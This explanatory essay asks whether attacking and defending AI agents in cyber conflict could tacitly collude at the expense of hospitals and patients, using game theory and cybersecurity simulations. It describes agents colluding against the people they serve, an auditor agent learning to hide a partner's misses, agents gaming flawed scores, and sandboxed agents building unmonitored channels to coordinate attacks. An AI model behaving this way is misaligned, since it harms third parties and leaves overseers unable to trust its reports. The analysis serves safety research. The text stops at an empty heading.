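# Could opposing AI systems in cyber conflict collude or settle at the expense of those they serve?

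## The claim and the terms it uses

Cyber conflict is the contest between those who break into computer networks and those who defend them. AI agents already carry out much of the attacking, and governments and companies are building agents to do more of the defending. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent of this kind as usually a large language model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats. Some researchers worry that agents on opposing sides could come to hold back against each other, or even strike deals, in ways that harm the people who depend on the outcome.

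Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that watches its network every night to defend it. An intruder's agent has a clerk's stolen password and returns every night for patient records. The hospital scores its agent on what the hospital can see. The agent gains points for removing intruders and loses points for discovered damage, false alarms and searches that slow down a ward. The intruder scores its own agent on how long it keeps its access and how many records it steals.

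On some nights the attacking agent steals thousands of records, and the defending agent searches the logs intensively and disconnects machines, including some the nurses need. Both agents score badly. On other nights the attacking agent copies only a few dozen records, the defending agent runs a routine check and finds nothing, and both score fairly well. After enough nights, each agent may settle into the second pattern because it scored worse under the first, even though the two have never communicated and records are still being stolen.

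A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The defending agent's principal is the hospital, and the attacking agent's principal might be a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. The patients are stakeholders because they bear the result, though they control neither agent. Principals are often stakeholders too. The hospital will have to answer for the leak, and the gang may be getting less than it wanted from an agent that takes forty records a night when it could have taken all of them.

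### What counts as collusion

Restraint means attacking or defending less hard than one could. Whether it amounts to collusion depends on who gains and who loses. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. It defines collusion for learning agents in games that run over many steps and depend partly on chance, and in which no player sees everything. A network intrusion fits that description fairly well.

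Write $\pi$ for the strategies that all the agents follow when they compete, $\pi'$ for their strategies after some change, and $U^i$ for the payoff of agent $i$. A group $C$ colludes, as Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) restate the definition in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, when

$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)\ \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)\ \text{ for every } i \notin C.$$

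In the weak form of collusion, everyone in the group is better off than under competition, and everyone outside it is worse off. The strong form also requires a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs.

In an example with invented numbers, a noisy night is worth 2 to the hospital's agent and 1 to the intruder's, and the patients lose 2. A quiet night is worth 4 and 3 to the agents, and the patients lose 5 because the theft never stops. Moving from noisy nights to quiet ones benefits both agents and harms the patients, so the quiet nights meet the weak form of the claim. They may well not meet the strong form. If the defending agent could get 6 by searching hard and throwing the intruder out on a night when the intruder expected a light check, it would have a reason to break the pattern, so the pattern would not be an equilibrium.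 Over many nights the pattern can be an equilibrium, provided that each agent can notice a change in the other's behavior and respond to it.

If the two opponents in a cyber conflict are the only agents in the game, a group that contains both leaves nobody outside to lose, and the second half of the formula has nothing to apply to. The patients and the hospital must therefore be included as parties with their own payoffs, although they make no moves. The outcome then depends heavily on how the hospital scores its agent. If the score reflected exactly what the hospital cares about, including undiscovered theft, any harm to the hospital would count equally against the agent, and the agent could not gain at the hospital's expense. But the hospital cannot score theft it does not detect. Even a perfectly faithful agent might not protect the patients, since a hospital could itself prefer a leak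 that nobody hears about to a fight that closes the emergency department.

The weak form is also too broad. Suppose the defending agent cut back its searches to save computing time, without regard to the intruder. Both agents gain and the patients lose, so this is collusion under the formula, though most people would call it negligence. A fall in effort on both sides is therefore poor evidence of collusion by itself. Better evidence would be that each agent's restraint responds to the other's, for instance if the intruder becomes noisier whenever the searches intensify and quieter when they ease off.

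Foxabbott and colleagues define collusion by payoffs, without reference to secrecy or intention. Other writers include them. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), for example, a paper on colluding agents in social media and online shopping, defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. That definition suits a shopping platform, but in a network intrusion no single designer sets the rules for both sides, and two agents that have merely adapted to each other have no secret to keep. The payoff definition applies more widely, and it does not require deciding what an agent "means" by its behaviour. Reid and colleagues similarly use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming human-like intent.

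Collusion is explicit when the agents arrange it through messages. Zeng and Rudzicz give an example from a bluffing game for four language-model agents, in which a player lays cards face down and makes a claim about them, which the next player may challenge. They offered one agent a private channel to a rival of its choice. The two rivals can use it to share their hands and stop challenging each other, which puts the other two players at a disadvantage because they still face challenges as before.

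Tacit collusion doesn't require a communication channel. The agents observe and react to each other's actions, as in the hospital case, so there is no agreement for an investigator to find. Even when agents have a channel, their messages may not help an investigator much. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied test environments in which collusion had emerged without instructions. In one of them, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

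A settlement is a deliberate bargain between opponents that divides what they were fighting over. For example, an intruder's agent might offer to leave a hospital's intensive-care systems alone if the hospital's agent stops guarding the billing database. A settlement can be collusion if it leaves outsiders worse off than a fight would have. It can also leave everyone better off, and some patients might accept the deal in this example.

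### Three versions of the claim

The worry that AI systems could collude in cyber conflict takes at least three forms, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

The hospital case is an example of learned restraint between opponents. Neither agent has to model the other or recognize that a deal exists. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which actions that earn reward become more likely) could be enough to produce it, and so perhaps could a language-model agent that keeps notes on what has worked. However, the same opponents must meet repeatedly, and there must be some outcome that both prefer to an all-out fight.

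Coordination among agents on the same side is a different worry. These agents work for the same principal, or at least start with compatible tasks, and they combine against outsiders or their supervisors. Rose and colleagues describe a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which agents confined to sandboxes built unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties. The incident began in a laboratory exercise but spread beyond it. It isn't evidence about opponents, because those agents had little to fight each other over, while the hospital case is hard because its two agents have conflicting goals. Coordination on one side could still hurt the hospital. For example, if it ran one agent to hunt intruders and another to audit the hunter, the auditor might learn not to report what the hunter had missed.

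Deliberate settlement between advanced systems on opposing sides is the version that requires the most of the agents. Each must work out the other's goals, find a division that both prefer to fighting, and have reason to expect the other to keep to it. The agents' aims must also have drifted from their principals' aims, or their principals must have given them wide authority to bargain. An agent that faithfully served the hospital would settle only on terms the hospital would accept, and any losers would then be the patients.

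### How far attack and defence run themselves

Attack is well ahead of defence. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) identifies the tools behind the rise as "agentic offensive frameworks", which security professionals wrote to test their own networks and which attackers now combine with cheap open models. Attackers reportedly used the best known of these, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups have adopted it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the security firm Infrawatch has counted 8,105 internet hosts running such frameworks,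 though some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

According to the NCSC, these tools exploit old weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and badly configured services, and don't let the typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach. They are faster and cheaper than a human intruder and search more thoroughly, but they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect.

Defence lags mainly because of organisational politics, according to Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Defenders can't run an agent just to see what breaks, as attackers can. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the safest ones first, which often means actions that advise a human without changing the system itself. In Martin's report, Chismon judges that autonomous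 defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

Britain is paying to change that, with £60 million committed to the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports. The NCSC plans to use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to fend off threats in real time, according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. These agents would be opponents by role but serve the same principal. If they trained against each other and learned to go easy, the principal would receive reassuring reports about a network that was still weak.

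Given these facts, the hospital case is a little ahead of its time. On a typical network in late 2026, the attacking agent probably faces a human team with some automated help, and it tends to be loud, unlike the hospital's intruder. It also may not stay for a second night if it can reach an easier target in a few seconds. The NCSC does warn, however, that future frameworks could put stealth first. The penalty for disruptive searches is already realistic. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout told Professional Security that in medical systems, among others, the wrong defensive action can disrupt as much as the attack itself. A hospital that takes this seriously will sensibly penalise its agent for heavy-handed searching, but the penalty also makes a quiet intruder convenient for the agent.

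### The main positions

Some people think the risk follows from known results on learning agents. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, write that multi-agent systems can develop collusive strategies much like those long seen in human markets, and people who hold this view see no obvious reason why computer networks would be an exception. Sceptics reply that cyber conflict lacks the conditions that let collusion survive in a market, since opponents hide their moves, come and go, and mostly want things they can gain only at the other side's expense. Others think sufficiently advanced systems would bargain on purpose, whether or not training had made them inclined to. Still others would say that some restraint between opponents is good for everyone, because an all-out fight inside a hospital's network could hurt patients more than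 a contained theft does.

The evidence on these positions is mostly indirect. A direct test would put a learning attacker and a learning defender on a realistic network for many rounds, score each on its own reward, measure separately how the network's owner and users fared, and check whether each agent's restraint depended on the other's behaviour. Most of the evidence covers only one part of this in a different setting, such as prices in a simulated market or alliances in a card game. Testing each agent alone cannot fill the gap, because agents that are safe individually can combine into an unsafe system, as Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. They include covert collusion among the dangers, and they describe the class of threats they study as "not yet widely observed in practice".

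## Game theory on when opponents gain by holding back

Two opponents can collude only if some outcome is better for both of them than an all-out fight. No such outcome exists in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. If the attacker's payoff $U^A$ and the defender's payoff $U^D$ always satisfy $U^A + U^D = 0$, then any change that adds 3 to the attacker's payoff takes 3 from the defender's. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion requires both payoffs to rise, which cannot happen here. Repeating the game makes no difference, because a hundred rounds that each sum to zero also sum to zero in total. The same is true of a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to some other fixed number. If cyber conflict were a two-player game of this kind and affected nobody else, there would be no reason to worry about collusion.

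### A third player

With three players, two can collude against the third even if the payoffs sum to a constant. If the three share 12 points a round and normally get 4 each, two of them might coordinate to take 5 each and leave the third with 2.

*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) describes TeamUP, a program that looks for partners among its rivals without sending messages. The researchers tested it on the Lemonade Stand Game, in which three sellers repeatedly choose where to stand. TeamUP uses its rivals' past moves to distinguish those who stay where they are from those who keep moving to the best reply to another player's last move. It then tries to get a rival to follow it, since two players who respond to each other predictably can gain at the third's expense. When tested on the game's first tournament, TeamUP did better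 than the strategy that had won it.

Two intruders on one server could do something similar if they stopped evicting each other. In the hospital case, though, the patients are the third player that matters. Even if the payoffs of the intruder's agent, the hospital's agent and the patients summed to a constant every night, the two agents could still gain at the patients' expense, and the patients could not respond as a lemonade seller can. However, intruders hide, so it is harder for them to check whether a partner is reliable than it is for the sellers, who all see where everyone stood in the last round.

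### Why the payoffs don't cancel out

Even between two players, real attack and defence is a general-sum game, meaning that some outcomes are better for both sides than others. An intruder who exploits a secret software flaw may be unable to use it again once defenders notice. Cleaning an infected machine takes staff time and stops people working, and the intruder gains nothing from these losses. Outsiders also suffer losses that neither side's payoff includes.

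Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game*, model an attacker that spreads through a network and earns one point for each machine it has infected when it leaves. The defender loses the same amount, but can end the game at any time by shutting the network down, which leaves both with nothing. The defender's best strategy is then to shut down before anything happens. To make the game realistic, they had to add a very large penalty for shutting down when no attacker is present, which meant the two sides' payoffs no longer cancelled out. The defender now has to wait for several alerts before it acts, and an attacker that knows the threshold can keep stealing until the alerts reach it. The penalty therefore lets the attacker operate for a while without any agreement between the two sides.

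More recent models start from general-sum payoffs. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, treat their simulated contests as general-sum because the two players "value the same outcome differently". Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, give separate values to the cost of an attack, the cost of defence and the loss of the asset. In one of their settings an attack costs 0.45 and yields 1 if it succeeds, while defence costs 0.4 and stops half of all attacks. The asset is worth 1, and so is avoiding a breach. For a single encounter between one attacker and one defender, their formulas give these payoffs:

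| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stands down |
|---|---|---|
| Defender defends | defender −0.40, attacker 0.05 | defender 0.60, attacker 0 |
| Defender does nothing | defender −1.00, attacker 0.55 | defender 0, attacker 0 |

The attacker does better by attacking whatever the defender does, and the defender's better reply to an attack is to defend, so the two end up in the top left cell. If both stood down, their combined payoff would rise by 0.35, but the attacker would lose 0.05, so it has no reason to hold back unless the defender pays it. Any payment between 0.05 and 0.40 would leave both better off, though it would look a lot like a ransom. A general-sum game therefore leaves room for a deal but doesn't guarantee that both sides gain from restraint alone.

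### FlipIt, a game of stealthy takeover

Restraint benefits both sides in *FlipIt*, a well-known game from van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013). Two players compete for one resource, such as a machine, a password or an encryption key, and either can seize it at any moment by making a move. Neither can see when the other moves, and a player learns who held the resource only by moving. Each player's payoff is the share of time it controls the resource, minus a penalty $k$ for every move it makes per unit of time.

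In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds an insider to the game, keeps this periodic version because it captures regular defensive checks and persistent attacks. Let the defender move at rate $\alpha_D$ and the attacker at rate $\alpha_A$, and suppose that the defender moves at least as often. Then the payoffs are

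$$\beta_D = 1 - \frac{\alpha_A}{2\alpha_D} - k\alpha_D, \qquad \beta_A = \frac{\alpha_A}{2\alpha_D} - k\alpha_A.$$

The fraction $\alpha_A/\alpha_D$ is the chance that the attacker moves between two consecutive moves by the defender. When it does, it moves halfway through the interval on average, so it holds the machine for half the interval, which explains the factor of 2. If the attacker is the faster player, the same formulas apply with the roles swapped.

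The two shares of control always sum to 1, so the payoffs sum to $1 - k(\alpha_D + \alpha_A)$. The players can therefore gain jointly from collusion only by reducing their total cost of moving. Each player's share of control depends only on the ratio of the two move rates, so if both slow down in the same proportion, they keep the same shares and reduce that cost.

Suppose each move costs a side $k$, the value of one day's control of the machine. In the Nash equilibrium, both sides move at rate $1/(2k)$, or once every two days. Each controls the machine half the time but spends as much on moves as that control is worth, so both earn 0. If both move every four days instead, each still controls the machine half the time but spends only 1/4 per day on moves, and so earns 1/4 per day.

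This truce isn't an equilibrium if the players set their rates only once. The best reply to an opponent that moves at a slower rate $\alpha$ is to move at rate $\sqrt{\alpha/(2k)}$. Against an opponent at the halved rate of $1/(4k)$, that comes to about $0.354/k$, or one move every 2.8 days. The cheater then controls the machine about 65% of the time and earns

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.29,$$

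while the other side's payoff falls from 0.25 to about 0.10. Cheating gains only about 0.04, because the extra moves eat up most of what the extra control is worth.

### Who loses when both sides slow down

The intruder controls the machine half the time with or without the truce, so the users don't obviously lose. The truce lengthens the intruder's average spell of control from one day to two and makes these spells half as frequent.

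If harm is proportional to time under the intruder's control, users are no worse off, and the truce is not collusion under the payoff definition. If harm grows with the square of the length of each spell of control, total harm doubles. That would be more realistic for an intruder who needs time to spread from one machine to the rest of the network. But an intruder who copies the whole patient database in the first minute does all the damage at the start of each spell, so fewer spells mean less harm. Patients may also gain from fewer clean-ups if each one disrupts a ward. FlipIt shows why both opponents would want to slow down, but it leaves out the facts about the intrusion that determine whether anyone else suffers.

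### Driving the intruder out

The defender may have a better option than a truce. Van Dijk and colleagues also consider an attacker that knows the defender's rate in advance and chooses its best reply. With equal costs, the defender should commit to a rate just above $1/(2k)$. The attacker then can't earn back the cost of a move before losing the machine again, so it drops out. The defender keeps almost 1/2, twice what it gets from the truce, and the users are rid of the intruder. Security research often uses models in which the defender commits first. Los Angeles International Airport used one called ARMOR, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount.

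However, driving the attacker out is worthwhile for the defender only if the attacker's moves cost at least about 54% as much as the defender's. Suppose they cost half as much. If neither player knows how often the other moves, the defender's equilibrium payoff is 0 and the attacker's is 0.5, and the attacker controls the machine 75% of the time. If the attacker knows the defender's rate, the defender does best to move only a quarter as often as before. The defender's payoff then rises to 0.0625 and the attacker's to 0.75, and the attacker controls the machine 87.5% of the time. Both players are better off, but anyone who suffers from the attacker's presence is worse off. This meets the weak form of the payoff definition without repeated play or any threat of retaliation, although most people would say that the defender had mostly given up.

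Cheap attack tools push real conflicts towards the case where both sides gain by holding back, especially where the defender's response is still expensive, while cheap defence has the opposite effect. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend lowering the defender's costs, for example by running servers as virtual machines that staff can rebuild from a clean copy. If the defender's moves cost a tenth as much as the attacker's, each side gains only 0.025 when both move half as often, so neither has much reason to collude.

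### When restraint can last

The folk theorem for repeated games explains how a truce could last even when players are tempted to cheat. Roughly, if players are patient and likely to meet again, almost any achievable combination of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum its opponents could hold it to. Players sustain the equilibrium by punishing anyone who departs from it. In a two-player zero-sum game, no outcome gives both players more than their minimum, so the theorem doesn't support a truce. In FlipIt with equal costs, the minimum is 0, since a player can always drop out, and a truce that gives each player 1/4 qualifies. More lopsided divisions also qualify. The theorem doesn't predict that players will find a truce, and the full contest remains an equilibrium.

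Van Dijk and colleagues note that when both players adapt to each other, FlipIt comes to resemble a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which two players can cooperate, cheat or retaliate. They leave open how much cooperation good play would then involve. FlipIt isn't strictly a repeated game, because players move in continuous time, can't see each other's moves and carry control over from one move to the next. But we can approximate it as one by treating each month as a round in which both sides move at a steady rate.

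Let $g$ be what a player gains by cheating for one round, and $q$ the chance that the other side notices. Assume that a detected breach ends the truce for good, and that there are no false alarms. Each later round of full contest then costs the cheater $L$ compared with the truce. The last quantity, $x$, is the weight a player gives to the next round. It is the discount factor (how much a payoff next round is worth today) multiplied by the chance of meeting the same opponent again. The expected cost of cheating once is $qL(x + x^2 + x^3 + \cdots)$, so restraint lasts if

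$$g \le \frac{qLx}{1-x}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad x \ge \frac{g}{g + qL}.$$

In the FlipIt example, $g$ is about 0.043 and $L$ is 0.25. The value of $x$ must exceed about 0.15 if the other side always notices cheating, 0.63 if it notices one time in ten, and about 0.945 if it notices one time in a hundred. For players who don't discount the future, $x$ is the chance of another round, and the thresholds correspond to conflicts averaging 1.2, 2.7 and 18 rounds. Neither agent has to know the formula, since pricing algorithms in simulations have learned by trial and error to punish a rival's price cuts.

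Milder restraint is easier to sustain. If both sides move at 81% of the full rate instead of 50%, each earns only about 0.10, but with $q = 0.01$ the threshold for $x$ falls from 0.945 to 0.84. This assumes smaller-scale cheating is just as easy to notice, which it probably isn't. Still, two agents could more plausibly drift into a slight slowdown than into a near-ceasefire.

### The sceptic's case

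Most of the sceptics' reasons for doubting that collusion could survive in cyber conflict correspond to a term in the formula. Hidden identities lower $x$, because a player can't reward or punish an opponent it doesn't recognise. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that most AI agents today run on credentials borrowed from people or other software, and that when agents delegate tasks to one another, it can be impossible to tell which agent did what. They are mainly concerned with audit trails, but identification should be harder still when the other side is trying to hide. If a defender recognises a returning intruder only one time in three, $x$ can't exceed 0.33. A value of 0.33 is enough for a truce if cheating is always noticed, but far too low if it is noticed one time in ten.

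Having many attackers lowers $q$. When ten intruders share a network and one returns to full speed, the defender sees only a modest rise in activity and can't tell who caused it. Free entry lowers $L$, the value of keeping the truce. In the full contest with equal costs, everyone earns 0, so newcomers have no reason to join. A truce with a payoff of 0.25 gives them a reason, and they keep arriving until most of the gain is gone. Entry is cheap because anyone can now run an attack with free tools. Since $q$ and $L$ enter the formula only as a product, cutting $L$ to a tenth is as damaging as cutting $q$ to a tenth.

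Stealth also lowers $q$, and in FlipIt restraint lowers it further. Players can find out who controls the machine only by moving, so a defender that moves half as often also checks half as often. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, mentions a variant in which players can check whether they are in control before moving. A real defender can likewise inspect a machine without wiping it, but the inspection may miss a skilled intruder.

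Attackers also tend to know more than defenders, which makes an equal truce less attractive to them. An intruder who tries to log in with a stolen password finds out whether the hospital has changed it, but the hospital can change a password without ever learning that it was stolen. Van Dijk and colleagues model an attacker that learns, each time it moves, when the defender last moved. The defender should move at unpredictable times against such an attacker. With equal costs, the best purely random schedule they analyse earns the defender about 0.13 and the attacker 0.54. This attacker would turn down a truce that gave each side 0.25, though one that gave the attacker a larger share might still suit both.

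The formula also assumed that there are no false alarms. Suppose that cheating sets off an alarm one time in ten, but the alarm also goes off in one of every twenty rounds when nobody cheats. The threshold for $x$ then rises from 0.63 to about 0.81, and even if nobody ever cheats, a false alarm ends the truce after about twenty rounds on average. Players could forgive each other after a few rounds of fighting, but milder punishment deters less. False alarms seem to me a bigger obstacle than impatience on a hospital network, where harmless oddities set off alerts all the time.

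### Where the formula favours restraint

The sceptic's conditions don't always hold. State-backed intruders often stay in the same network for years or return to it, moving slowly to avoid attention, so a defender may well face the same opponent again. These intruders also have fewer competitors than an ordinary criminal gang, and more to lose if the defender does a full search.

Whether intruders share a model may matter more than whether the same intruder returns. If hundreds of intruders run the same model, a defending agent meets much the same behaviour each time, whoever sent them. Deterrence depends on whether the cheater bears the later losses. An intruder that leaves for good loses nothing if a hospital it attacked treats the next one more harshly. But if a developer trains one model on the results of all its copies, a loss that one copy causes another also lowers the reward from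 which the model learns. The model can then learn restraint even if no single copy faces the same defender twice. Once training stops, the model no longer learns from these losses, though it may keep the restraint it has learned.

Faster contact between AI agents helps a truce only if the agents also get more evidence about each other per month, or retaliate sooner. Agents can meet thousands of times a day, which can push $x$ close to 1, but shorter rounds may also raise the threshold $x$ has to reach. Suppose an intruder has an even chance of leaving within a year. With monthly rounds, $x$ is about 0.944, just short of the 0.945 needed when $q = 0.01$. With weekly rounds, $x$ rises to 0.987, but a week of activity contains less evidence than a month. If $q$ shrinks in proportion, the threshold rises to 0.987 as well.

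Bashir and colleagues provide some evidence that repeated contact favours secure defence rather than a truce. They simulated agents that both attack and defend. Attack and defence coexisted across a wide range of settings when any agent could meet any other. When each agent met only its four neighbours on a grid, defenders formed clusters that suppressed attacks, and secure defence prevailed across a much wider range of settings. However, these agents only copy others that earn more. They don't remember who attacked them and can't retaliate, so the simulation leaves out the mechanism behind the folk theorem.

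### An agent's reward and its principal's interest

So far each player has pursued its own payoff, but an AI agent pursues whatever its training or instructions reward. Two agents can therefore be in a general-sum game even if their principals are in a zero-sum one.

Suppose the hospital and a criminal gang care only about stolen records, and each record is worth as much to the gang as it costs the hospital. The hospital again scores its agent only on what it can see, at minus 10 points per reported incident and minus 1 point per hour of downtime. The gang gives its agent one point per record. With invented figures for a month:

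| | Open fighting | Quiet pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Records stolen | 100 | 130 |
| Hospital's interest | −100 | −130 |
| Gang's interest | 100 | 130 |
| Reported incidents | 4 | 0 |
| Hours of downtime | 20 | 2 |
| Defending agent's score | −60 | −2 |
| Attacking agent's score | 100 | 130 |

Both agents score better in the quiet pattern, but the hospital loses 30 more records. This can happen even if only the hospital's scoring is flawed, since the gang's agent does exactly what the gang wants. If the gang scored its agent on how long it kept its access, the quiet pattern might yield only 60 records, and the gang would lose out. When the principals' interests are zero-sum, any change in the number of stolen records hurts one and helps the other, even if both agents have drifted from their instructions.

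A badly chosen penalty can do similar damage in FlipIt. A defending agent's score subtracts a penalty $k$ for each move, which need not match the move's true cost to the hospital. Suppose the true cost of a move is the same for both sides and the intruder knows the agent's schedule. An agent scored on the true cost would commit to a schedule fast enough to drive the intruder out. If the hospital doubles the penalty because it worries about disruption on the wards, the agent's best schedule is so slow that the intruder controls the machine 87.5% of the time. The hospital's payoff, calculated with the true cost, falls from almost 0.5 to about 0.09, even though the agent maximizes its score.

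## Simulations in which attacking and defending agents both learn

Game theory can show when two agents would gain by holding back, but not whether they would learn to do so. Researchers have trained attacking and defending agents against each other on simulated networks for years, and these simulations might show whether they would. But none of the studies described here was designed to look for collusion, and several use rewards that make it impossible.

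### How a simulated network trains an agent

CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym) is a widely used simulator that provides the networks for the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes the network in the second challenge, which has three sections. The first contains five user computers, the second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third contains three operational machines and a critical server. The attacker ("red") starts on one user computer. It scans for other machines, exploits their weaknesses and raises its privileges until it reaches the critical server, where it can disrupt services with the Impact action. The defender ("blue") can monitor the network, analyse a machine, set up decoys, remove an intruder's software or restore a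 machine to a clean state.

The game's state records facts about each machine, such as who controls it, and each side sees only part of that state. At every step both sides choose a move, then the simulator updates the state and gives out rewards. In this challenge, blue loses points as the infection spreads. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these rewards to adjust each agent. After a few hundred or a thousand steps, the episode ends and the network resets.

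Often only one side learns. CybORG comes with scripted attackers such as B-line, which heads straight for the critical server. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the defender learns while the attacker follows a fixed rule. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) instead trains an attacker, with a language model setting its strategy every 20 steps, against a ready-made defender.

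A fixed attacker can't collude, because it does the same thing however the defender behaves. The defender can still learn half of the hospital pattern. The reward-design study gives the attacker's moves different values depending on whether the attacker is "aggressive" or "stealthy", and suggests the defender may see little wrong with a stealthy attacker's moves. But the attacker's stealth isn't a response to the defender going easy on it.

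In self-play, both sides learn by playing each other, so each could in principle adapt to the other's restraint. The rewards determine whether restraint would benefit them.

### Self-play with zero-sum rewards

*Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) models an intrusion as a question of timing. The attacker decides when to break in and when to leave. The defender has seven measures, which it must take in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all incoming traffic. The last measure stops the attacker but also cuts off every client. The attacker sees everything, while the defender sees only security alerts and uses them to work out the probability that an intrusion is under way. If intrusions tend to produce more alerts, the defender's best reply to any given attacker is to act once this probability passes a threshold,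 which rises as the defender runs out of measures.

The agents learned by fictitious self-play, in which each side repeatedly trains against a mixture of all the other's past strategies and adds the resulting strategy to its own mixture. Hammar and Stadler ran 500 iterations four times and tested the strategies on an emulated network with 31 components and simulated clients. As the attacker learned, two simple rules for when to act did worse, while the learned defender improved. By the end, the two sides' strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium.

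The attacker's reward is always the negative of the defender's, so the attacker earns points when the defender disrupts clients over a false alarm, though a real intruder would gain nothing. Because the game is zero-sum, these agents can't both gain by holding back, unlike the players in FlipIt. The emulated network includes clients, but they have no score of their own.

In *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025) trained both sides on the CAGE 2 network, again with zero-sum rewards. During training, a neural network that sees both sides' observations estimates the value of every pair of moves. The algorithm treats these values as a payoff table, computes its Nash equilibrium and trains both agents towards it.

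After 1,000 rounds of training, Xie and colleagues tested the defender against B-line, a scripted attacker, rather than the attacker it had trained with. The defender's average reward levelled off at about −5,663 per episode of 1,000 steps, with a spread of about 4,350 either way. An average of 107 Impact moves succeeded per episode. The paper presents these as evidence of the defender's "offensive effectiveness", but by its own definition they are the attacker's successes. They are more likely to reflect poor training than a defender going easy on its opponent, since a scripted attacker has nothing to offer in return.

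*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the hospital case because the same attacker and defender keep adapting to each other during the conflict. Each starts with a model of the game that may be wrong and revises it as evidence comes in. The researchers also measured one kind of harm to users, the share of legitimate client traffic that the defence blocked. They tested the method on a working copy of a network with 64 virtual servers and compared it with several settings of Snort, a standard intrusion-prevention system. The learned defence and one Snort setting blocked the least client traffic, while the learned defence and a different Snort setting blocked the most attack traffic. However, the share of client traffic blocked doesn't capture harm from stolen data, and the rewards are again zero-sum.

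### Self-play where both sides could gain

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games for Adaptive Moving Target* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) uses general-sum rewards to study moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing a system so that an intruder's knowledge of it goes out of date. In one experiment, the defender switches a web application between four configurations, each combining Python or PHP with one of two databases. The defender loses points for switching, to reflect downtime and slower service. It faces three types of attacker, each with between 34 and 269 possible attacks.

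This is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy first. Sengupta and Kambhampati point out that the defender could hardly get enough practice against real attackers, so it trains against simulated ones. The learned policy beat random switching in all four configurations, and in two of them it also beat another learning algorithm and the best previous fixed policy.

The simulated attacker adapts, but it can't take part in a truce that depends on retaliation. Each side chooses based on the current configuration, not the other's earlier behaviour, so neither can reward restraint or punish cheating. The model could still produce the kind of surrender that FlipIt allows when attacks take few resources, in which the defender commits to moving rarely and both sides gain. Sengupta and Kambhampati judge the web defence by the defender's reward, which accounts for disruption to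 users. We can't tell from that reward alone whether the attackers also gained or what happened to the users.

*Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) describes a game that gives both agents more freedom to hold back. Both learn, the rewards aren't zero-sum, and either side can choose to do nothing. One type of attacker tries to control at least 80% of the network, as a ransomware gang might, and the other tries to get the data on a single valuable machine. The defender detects 60% of attacks and gets false alarms 10% of the time. It earns 5,000 points for eliminating the attacker and loses up to 10 points for each action, and the game lasts at most 500 steps. There is no further penalty if the defender loses.

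A defender could easily learn to give up under these rewards. No defender beat the data thief in more than 4.6% of games, so the prize for winning added at most $0.046 \times 5{,}000 = 230$ points per game on average. If doing nothing loses no points, a defender whose actions lost it more than that would have scored better by doing nothing. The thief would have gained as well, and the network's owner would have lost.

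Yet Galinkin and colleagues report no truce between attacker and defender. In training, one side's reward tended to fall as the other's rose, whereas collusion would raise both. The defender's reward fell to near zero, which is also roughly what an idle defender would get. But the defenders' typical scores in the final tests were negative, so they were still taking actions that reduced their reward, in games they mostly lost.

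This is some evidence against the idea that general-sum rewards are enough to produce collusion. The evidence is weak because each game starts afresh, and agents cannot punish an opponent for what it did in an earlier game. The study also has no separate score for users.

### Language-model agents on both sides

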